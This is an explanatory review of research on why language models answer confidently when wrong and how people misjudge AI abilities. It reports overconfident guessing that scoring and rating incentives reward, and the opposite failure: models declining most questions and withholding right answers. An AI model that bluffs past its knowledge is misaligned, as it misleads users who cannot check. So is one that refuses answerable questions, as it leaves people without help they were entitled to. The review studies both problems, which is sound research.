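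*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show the results with the penalties applied.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
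| Points per 100 questions, errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini would score higher if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.08 points. With a penalty of 1 point or more, both models would score lower than one that declines every question.

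GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini because it declined more questions, not because it could answer fewer correctly. When prompted to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. The extra guesses gave GPT-5-mini about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones.

### How confident errors begin and persist

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to benchmark scoring, which then discourages developers from removing those errors.

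The argument about pretraining starts from training text that contains no false statements. Even then, the model has to learn which new statements would be valid. Any model that generates text can also serve as a classifier, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose someone tests this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and it mislabels a share e of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the text the model generates is at least

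2e − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors and δ measures miscalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days that get a 70% forecast. Here, δ compares how much probability the model and the training text each give to the statements that the classifier labels valid.

Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier's error rate e is close to zero, and the formula allows a model to make almost no spelling mistakes. But if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, nothing distinguishes the right date from the other 364. The classifier can then do no better than chance, so e is about one half. Because |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is also tiny for birthdays, a calibrated model that states such birthdays will get nearly all of them wrong.

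For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This follows from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

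The proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would have a large δ, because it would not reproduce the mix of statements in its training text. The usual pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero. Later training can change that, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several tuning methods reduce hallucinations.

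"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that benchmark scoring discourages models from admitting they don't know. Of the ten influential benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. A reply that admits not knowing could therefore score lower than one that is partly false.

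Developers consult such scores when they choose training data, methods and models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that they also use GSM8K's school mathematics problems directly in reinforcement learning, where a response earns no reward unless it contains a number matching the reference answer.

### Objections to the argument

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. Invented references show why this matters. The once-only rule predicts few of them, because a published article usually appears in many places, including journals, personal web pages and other articles' bibliographies. Yet they are a well-known failure of language models. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks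 store titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that counting how often facts appear gives a minimum error rate and may not show where most errors occur.

The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the framework's original 2024 version, a fact is anything in the body of text the training data come from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The proof also leaves aside the falsehoods in real training text, which would raise the error rate further.

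The claim about incentives is harder to test. The arithmetic is certain, but it shows only which behaviour earns a higher score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and scored lower than an older model, which is evidence that developers do not always follow the incentive. Kalai and colleagues did not measure how strongly leaderboards influence developers' decisions, or whether models would improve if the main benchmarks penalized errors.

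### Tuning on ratings

Tuning on human ratings can discourage hedging even without a benchmark. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and raters compare its specific answer with an admission that it does not know. If they prefer the specific answer unless they notice that it is wrong, and they notice 40% of errors, the specific answer wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of the comparisons. The admission would win most comparisons only if raters noticed more than 71% of the errors. Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, similarly argues in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the training after pretraining penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error.

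Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared training stages in four families of small open models. In one stage, the models were trained to imitate good answers, and in the next, they were trained on judgments about which of two answers is better. On multiple-choice questions, the models' confidence minus their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points higher after the second stage than before it. The four families share some training data and methods, and Moon did not test human ratings separately from other kinds of preference data. GPT-4 showed a similar change, with its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matching its accuracy after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning.

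### Whether models know when they are wrong

Declining to answer helps only if a model can distinguish questions it will probably get wrong from those it will probably get right. Researchers call this ability discrimination, and it differs from calibration. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user identify which answers are wrong.

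In one study of neurology questions, chatbots were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, gave eight chatbots 107 new multiple-choice questions and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 answered 84.1% correctly, compared with 64.9% for 16 trainee neurologists, but the correlation between its confidence and correctness was −0.09. Across the eight chatbots, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.18, and none was statistically significant.

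The study can't rule out a modest link between confidence ratings and accuracy, because ChatGPT-5 made only 17 errors and a five-point scale provides little information if a model gives nearly every answer the same rating. Still, a trainee who checked only the low-confidence answers would have had little reason to expect to find the mistakes.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether models recognize which problems they are likely to get wrong. The study used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in two versions with the same answer: a plain one and one with an added passage that looked relevant but was not needed. On average, 38 models answered 58.7% of the plain versions correctly, and the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. In a separate conversation, each model rated the problems' difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving them. The table groups the results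 by the ratings for the plain versions.

| Model's own rating | Right without the passage | Right with it | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% |

The passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models judged easy, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those they judged hardest. This is partly because 42% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest group had no right answers even without the passage, so the passage could not make them worse. When Akimitsu left out such pairs, the trend weakened and became statistically uncertain. The last column of the table is less sensitive to these pairs, because they have no right answers to lose, and it shows a smaller difference in the same direction.

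Even without the irrelevant passage, the models' difficulty ratings predicted accuracy only weakly (correlation −0.185). Models could pick out the hardest problems, but they were no more accurate on the problems they rated easiest than on the next-easiest group. They rated the versions with the passage as slightly easier on average, although that difference could be due to chance. A user who asked the models which problems needed checking would therefore have had little warning about the added passage.

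### Benchmarks that count wrong answers

Some testers now report wrong answers separately. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report published with the model. This score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

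AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures hallucination rate as Zhou and colleagues do, by dividing wrong answers by all failures (wrong answers plus declined questions). According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% in April 2026 but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. Of every 100 questions, it got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and declined about 6, so roughly 40% of the answers it gave were wrong. Reported hallucination rates for other 2026 models range from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Fable 5 at 48%.

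A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined everything would have a rate of zero.

### Telling a model what an error costs

A penalty that only the tester knows about cannot affect how a model answers a particular question. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, telling each model to answer only if its chance of being right was above a stated threshold. All four declined more often as the threshold rose. However, at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they all scored worse than a model that declined every question, which means that when they did answer, they were right less often than the threshold required.

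Small open models respond more to a prompt's wording than to the confidence threshold it sets. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share they declined by less than one percentage point.

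Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. Their decisions still barely depended on the threshold. The results for the four leading models suggest that larger models do better at this, but a model that often declines to answer is not necessarily weighing its chances of being right.

Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by converting a confidence signal into a probability and withholding any answer whose probability is below the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never produce more answers. But the conversion has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another at a threshold of 75%, the method scored lower than the "I abstain" instruction.

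### The cost of declining

When a model declines to answer, it also loses some answers it would have got right. In the experiment with the four leading models, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The table shows the safeguard's effect when the questions did not mention a penalty. The shares are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

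| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the safeguard | Errors avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1% | 61 / 9 / 30% | About 2 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7% | 42 / 14 / 44% | About 4 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4% | 36 / 15 / 49% | About 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33% | 34 / 20 / 46% | About 3 |

Accuracy fell for every model, which would discourage a developer who cares about leaderboards. The safeguard is a clear improvement for someone who acts on GPT-5's answers without checking them, because it cuts the share of answers that are wrong from 47% to 25%. Someone who can check an answer in seconds may prefer the original, which gives 49 useful answers per 100 questions. With the safeguard, GPT-5 gives 42 and leaves 44 questions unanswered. A system that declines this often is unreliable too if the user needs an answer. The safeguard also misses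 errors that a model repeats every time, which make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

Whether declining improves the remaining answers depends on which questions a model declines. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) gives the exact condition. The accuracy of the answers a model still gives, minus its accuracy on all the questions, equals

Cov(C, R)/P(R),

where C is 1 if the model's answer would be right and 0 if not, R is 1 if the model responds and 0 if it declines, and P(R) is the share of questions it answers. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right and declines 20 of them. If 15 of those 20 answers would have been wrong, 65 of the remaining 80 are right, or 81%. If it picks the 20 at random, about 56 of the remaining 80 are right, which is still 70%, and the user has lost 14 right answers for nothing.

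Models can easily decline too many questions. When the models Moon tested had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so declining 91% of the questions meant withholding many correct answers. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

Training that penalizes errors can lead a model to decline every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports that several research groups have encountered this "abstention trap". In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above their average. If the model declines every time, all the attempts score the same, so there is nothing to reinforce and the model may never learn to answer again.

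How confident a model should be before it answers also depends on the request. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than misstating an elevator's capacity, and they acknowledge that users rarely specify the confidence they require. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but it does not quantify the differences.

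## How people predict what an AI system can do

AI systems often answer when it would be better to decline, so users have to judge which requests a system can handle. Most people judge from a few answers they have seen. After seeing a chatbot explain a tax rule correctly, someone may trust it with a whole tax return. Another person may not trust it with anything after seeing it misspell a simple word. People tend to reason about an AI as they would about a person, which works only as long as the same things are hard for both.

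### Choosing what to ask

Vafa and colleagues build people's beliefs into the formula for accuracy. Let h(x|f) be the share of a person's requests to model f that are of kind x. With t(x) marking right answers as before, performance in use is

Σ h(x|f) t(x).

The person chooses h according to a belief b(x|f), their estimate of the chance that the model gets x right. For example, they might send only requests for which b is above 90%. A better model therefore changes performance both by getting more questions right and by changing which questions people ask.

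In an example from Vafa and colleagues, Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Model 2 is therefore at least as good as Model 1 on every question. After trying Model 1, a user correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic. After seeing Model 2 solve a multivariable problem, the user wrongly assumes that it can do all three kinds of math, as a person who solved that problem could.

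| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

Model 2 is less accurate in use, but it gives the user 100 more right answers. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses L points, Model 1 scores 100 and Model 2 scores 200 − 100L. Model 2 is the worse choice only if L is greater than 1, meaning a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. A user who knew about the gap in Model 2's abilities would ask it only the 200 questions it answers correctly.

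The general proof that a better model can do worse in use relies on an extreme case, in which people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof shows that such a reversal is possible, but how likely it is depends on how people form beliefs about what each model can do.

### What one answer leads people to expect of another

People who see a model get one question right or wrong may change how well they expect it to do on another. Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind these changes the human generalization function. To measure it, they showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then revealed how a model had done on a different question and let them revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from law and medicine to logic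 puzzles. The survey did not name any model.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of whether it could answer the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives people no reason to think a model can or can't do arithmetic. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and retrained it as responses came in. They collected 18,972 judgements, of which 492 each combined responses from at least eight people.

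BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimates on those 492 pairs with an AUROC of 0.81. A formula that used only whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People therefore respond to the content of the questions, and in similar enough ways for a program to learn the pattern. GPT-4, given only ten examples in its prompt, scored 0.64. However, the test pairs came from those that an earlier version of BERT had ranked most and least likely to change people's estimates, so BERT's score on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

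Mistakes changed people's beliefs about a model more than successes did. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would revise their beliefs after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. People hardly change their view of a model's ability in chemistry when it correctly answers a simple question about colour, but they are more likely to when it gets that question wrong. One participant explained that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

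Some of these inferences were wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do a short sum, but Llama 2 solved the problem and got the sum wrong. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions, then failed an almost identical one. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but did not correctly identify which of two short scenarios described something clearly morally wrong.

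People seem to be better at predicting other people than at predicting language models. In a small side experiment limited to chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers from language models with answers from 15 people, without telling participants which were which. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. For language models, participants' confidence was less clearly linked to success.

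### Whether stronger models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs match some models better than others. Each question a model gets right adds b to its score, where b is the probability people gave to it answering correctly. Each question it gets wrong adds α(1 − b), where α is the weight given to wrong answers. They divided the total by the highest possible total, so perfect beliefs would score 1. A person who weighs errors this way should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

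The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored highest at a 50% threshold and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

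The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the change in rank makes it look. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. Almost all the weight at that threshold falls on questions the model gets wrong, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people gave it a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to fail. They also gave Alpaca just over a 60% chance on the questions it failed. On a second measure of the same beliefs, GPT-4 was still the best at a 95% threshold and came last only at 99%.

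The beliefs in this comparison are also estimates. BERT predicted what people would think after seeing a single answer, and the team averaged the results over 500 sampled pairs of questions. A stronger model gets that single answer right more often, which raises people's expectations for other questions, including ones it will fail. People who had seen fifty answers might judge better. The score also does not simulate what people would do, since someone who required 99% confidence and had only 60% would not use the model.

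The results show that people remain fairly confident about questions that models get wrong, but are weak evidence that this problem gets worse as models improve. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the term "over-perception" for a related mistake, believing that an AI's scale improves its work more than it does.

### Why failing an easy task counts so heavily

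Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain people's inferences about AI with a theory they call human projection, in which people assume that a single underlying ability determines how well someone does on all the tasks in a field, and that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI.

Suppose a capable person solves 98% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a weak one solves 88% and 12%. An observer initially thinks a person is equally likely to be capable or weak, then sees that person's result on one task.

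| What the observer sees | How often a capable person does this | How often a weak person does this | Chance that the person is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| Fails a hard task | 50% | 88% | 36% |
| Solves an easy task | 98% | 88% | 53% |
| Solves a hard task | 50% | 12% | 81% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. After a failure on an easy task, for example, the value is 2/(2 + 12), or 14%. Failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability because capable people almost never do it, whereas solving one reveals little because nearly everyone can. The observer then applies the new estimate of ability to every other task in the field. If people regard ability in, say, mathematics as separate from ability in literature, this also fits the finding that, for most pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one doesn't change anyone's prediction about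 the other.

All of this is sound reasoning about people. It goes wrong for an AI whose failures have nothing to do with human difficulty. If an AI fails a fifth of all tasks, easy or hard, then failing an easy one is no worse a sign than failing a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that people perceive as

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0, for someone who judges the AI's difficulties correctly, to 1, for someone who relies entirely on human difficulty. They suggest that projection may be a reasonable fallback for people who know little about how an AI works, and that designing an AI to seem human encourages it.

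### Predictions for 414 mathematics problems

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict an AI's failures. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. People answered 67% correctly on average. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people.

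In one experiment, 911 people each predicted ChatGPT's success on ten problems, and 222 others predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. On average, they gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, almost exactly its true accuracy. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% of the hardest, which was too low. Knowing ChatGPT's overall accuracy would not have corrected these errors, because they had already estimated it well.

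For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' predicted chance of success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person. The decline may have been smaller for ChatGPT because participants thought of it as a strong student, rather than because they thought it worked differently from a person. Among those predicting a person's results, the most optimistic tenth showed nearly the same decline as those predicting ChatGPT's.

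In the next part of the experiment, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. The estimates imply that success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 points more than success on one of the easiest, and that failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Both results fit the theory. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar result by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy. People who think a system is less accurate after such errors may not use it less.

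### Choosing between a person and an AI

Projection can lead people to use AI either for every task or for none. If an AI beats people on hard problems, someone who fully projects infers that it has greater ability than people and expects it to beat them on easy problems too. If it does worse than people on easy problems, they infer that it has lower ability and expect it to do worse on hard ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person never settles on using AI for only one kind of task, even when that would be best.

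The second experiment used two sets of problems, one easy and one hard. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. For each of 60 problems, 30 from each set, participants chose either a person or the AI to solve it and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

| Who solves the problems | Easy set | Hard set | Overall | Expected right answers out of 20 |
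|---|---|---|---|---|
| People throughout | 78% | 23% | 50.5% | 10.1 |
| AI throughout | 66% | 66% | 66% | 13.2 |
| People for easy, AI for hard | 78% | 66% | 72% | 14.4 |

Using the AI for everything instead of splitting the work lowers accuracy by six percentage points, or 1.2 right answers out of 20. Not using it at all lowers accuracy by 21.5 points.

Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how they presented the AI. One group saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers, while the other saw a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% chose the best split, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. Choosing the AI for everything gave an accuracy of 66% and the best split gave 72%, so moving 19% of people from the first to the second raises the group's average by only about one point. The human-like design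 therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here, but the reduction would be larger if the AI were much worse than people at the easy tasks.

These percentages come from only 59 people in the Morgan group and 58 in the black-box group. In an earlier, larger sample of 150 and 159 people, the black-box group was also less likely to choose the AI for everything, but no more likely to find the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux believe many participants in that sample misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the later sample. The black-box presentation also made people expect less of the AI in general, but the difference in how many used it for everything remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

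Even in the Morgan group, more than half of the participants chose the best split. Under the theory, someone who fully projects would never choose it. Most participants must therefore have projected only partly, or learned enough from the 60 rounds to overcome the tendency to project.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People also judge an AI by how closely its mistakes resemble human ones. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to the closest one on a prepared list and shows its answer, which staff have checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

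The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which users asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. In each pair, parents had rated one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other. The team then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful conversations followed by two failures. About half saw reasonable failures, and the rest saw unreasonable ones.

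Unreasonable failures reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the reasonable-failure group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the unreasonable-failure group (about 6 people) used Dewey.

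Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction a mistake because Dewey was the same system in both cases and users found most of its answers helpful. But participants couldn't know that. An answer about baby food could reasonably suggest that a chatbot is bad at matching questions, and a parent choosing between several chatbots might be right to avoid it. The experiment shows that people infer a lot from the type of mistake, but not whether they infer too much. That depends on whether chatbots that make stranger mistakes also make more mistakes overall, which the researchers did not test.

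### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

Many requests, such as deciding how much to invest or give to charity, have no single right answer. When people predict what an AI would do in these cases, they draw on what people in general would do and on what they would do themselves. The second is called self-projection.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices with small real payoffs, and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. The chatbot was GPT-4o, prompted to answer immediately without reasoning. The table shows three of the choices.

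| Decision | People's average choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the bet, participants expected the AI to take slightly more risk than they did, but it took far less.

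Participants' predictions also tracked their own choices. For each extra token a participant gave to the stranger, they predicted that the AI would give about 0.35 tokens more. Participants might have been repeating their earlier answers, so He and colleagues included a version of the giving problem that was new to them. People who had been generous in the other versions again expected a more generous AI. In a follow-up in September 2025, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own choices to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

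As in the calculus example, a better system can leave users worse off if they misjudge it. In a mathematical model by He and colleagues, people ignore an AI whose choices suit them badly. When the AI improves somewhat, people who overestimate how well its choices suit them start to rely on it, even though they would still do better deciding for themselves. The experiment measured only predictions, so it does not show how often this happens.

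### Treating an AI as equally good at everything

People can learn that an AI is better at some subjects than others, but they tend to underestimate the differences. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems and human partners with similar accuracy in each subject.

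Participants who never saw their partner's results expected an AI to score 3.0 points higher than they did, and another person to score 0.8 points higher. Among those who saw results after each set, estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then changed little. Even after all 16 sets, participants rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

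Participants also expected an AI's scores in different subjects to rise and fall together more than a person's would, although the actual patterns were similar. When the less accurate AI systems did worse than expected overall, participants lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including two in which they had already underestimated the systems. This resembles the all-or-nothing reasoning in the delegation experiment.

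These results seem to conflict with self-projection in one respect, because participants' estimates for an AI depended less on their own scores than their estimates for another person did. But Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked how many factual questions an AI would get right, while He and colleagues asked what it would prefer. Someone may well expect an AI to answer many more questions correctly than they would and still expect it to share their taste for risk.

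Expectations also carry over between very different tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy was fixed in advance and differed between tasks. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Some carry-over makes sense for real systems, since a model that is better at one task is often better at others. But a chatbot's good grammar can also make people too confident in its travel advice.

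People overgeneralize in a similar way when they predict how much time AI will save them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that people expected AI help to shorten tasks by an average of 68.5 seconds. The help shortened difficult tasks by about 26 seconds and made no measurable difference to easy ones.

### Whether experience corrects these beliefs

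People learn from an AI's results, but slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with an ideal observer who combines earlier beliefs with new evidence using Bayes' rule. Suppose this observer starts with an estimate of 80%, held as firmly as if it came from eight successes in ten earlier tasks. If the AI then succeeds on five of the next ten tasks, the new estimate is (8 + 5)/20, or 65%. Participants moved in the right direction at roughly half the ideal speed, so a typical person would have reached only about 72%. Participants based their decisions to accept the AI's output mostly on these beliefs and less on its actual performance.

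General experience with AI may not help much either. He and colleagues found no evidence that people who reported using AI tools more often projected less or predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. However, the study compared different people, and everyday use rarely shows how a chatbot would play a prisoner's dilemma. Experience might help more with tasks whose results people can check.

Even someone who reasoned perfectly would need many observations to learn where an AI system is reliable. A system that fails one time in ten on some kind of request still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. A user who makes dozens of kinds of request would have to check hundreds of answers to find the weak spots, unless success on one kind reliably predicts success on another. Gans models this as mapping where an AI is reliable, which takes longer when tasks differ in many ways and when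 reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

People also stop receiving evidence about tasks they no longer give to the AI. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who believes an AI is useless never tries it, and so never finds out otherwise. Gans describes a similar problem, in which users who stick to the tasks they consider safe may not notice when a new version becomes good at the others. Dreyfuss and Raux also extend their theory to an AI that improves over time. They show that projection first delays its use and then leads people to use it too widely, including for tasks that humans do better.

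### Projection and newer models

The two main studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Later work extends them but doesn't repeat them on today's leading systems. Biswas and colleagues used a simulation, and He and colleagues used GPT-4o. People's expectations may be more or less accurate for newer models, even if people still form them in the same way.

People who judge AI by what humans find difficult probably used to trust it too much on school mathematics and now trust it too little. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a fifth of the TIMSS problems, including many that most people could solve, so these people were too trusting on easy problems. Leading models now make very few errors at this level, so anyone who still expects them to struggle with the hardest problems will mostly waste time checking correct answers.

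On other tasks, how hard people find a problem is a useful guide to whether an AI system will fail on it. In the Dutch word puzzles described earlier, even GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning failed far more often on the puzzles people found hardest, so a user who checked only those would catch a large share of its errors.

In Humanity's First Exam, people did better on visual prompts than on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while models did the opposite. The way the prompts were selected may exaggerate this contrast. A user who expected a model to make mistakes on the tasks people find hard would check its calculations but accept its count of the objects in a photograph, even though the count is much more likely to be wrong.

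## How trust and use respond to errors

People judge an AI system partly by the failures they have seen, which depend largely on luck. Suppose a system fails at random on 2% of requests, and everyone sends it the same mix of requests. After 20 requests each, about 67% of users (0.98^20) will have seen no failures, 27% will have seen one, and 6% will have seen two or more. Someone who has seen two might reasonably estimate the failure rate at 10% rather than 2%.

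A short run of successes is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system fails on 2% of requests, a user has to make 149 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

For the same reason, few users would notice an improvement. If a new version cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%, about 55% of users who send 20 requests to each version will see no failures from either. Roughly 13% will see more failures from the new version than from the old one.

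These figures assume that users recognize every failure. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT and found that most could assess its accuracy on subjects they knew, while others relied on outside checks. Users may therefore form their impression of a system mainly from requests on familiar subjects.

### Failures that people share

People also hear about failures from others. Dreyfuss and Raux mention a famous case in which ChatGPT passed a business school exam but could not count the r's in "strawberry". People share such examples because they are surprising, so the examples are not a random sample of what a system does.

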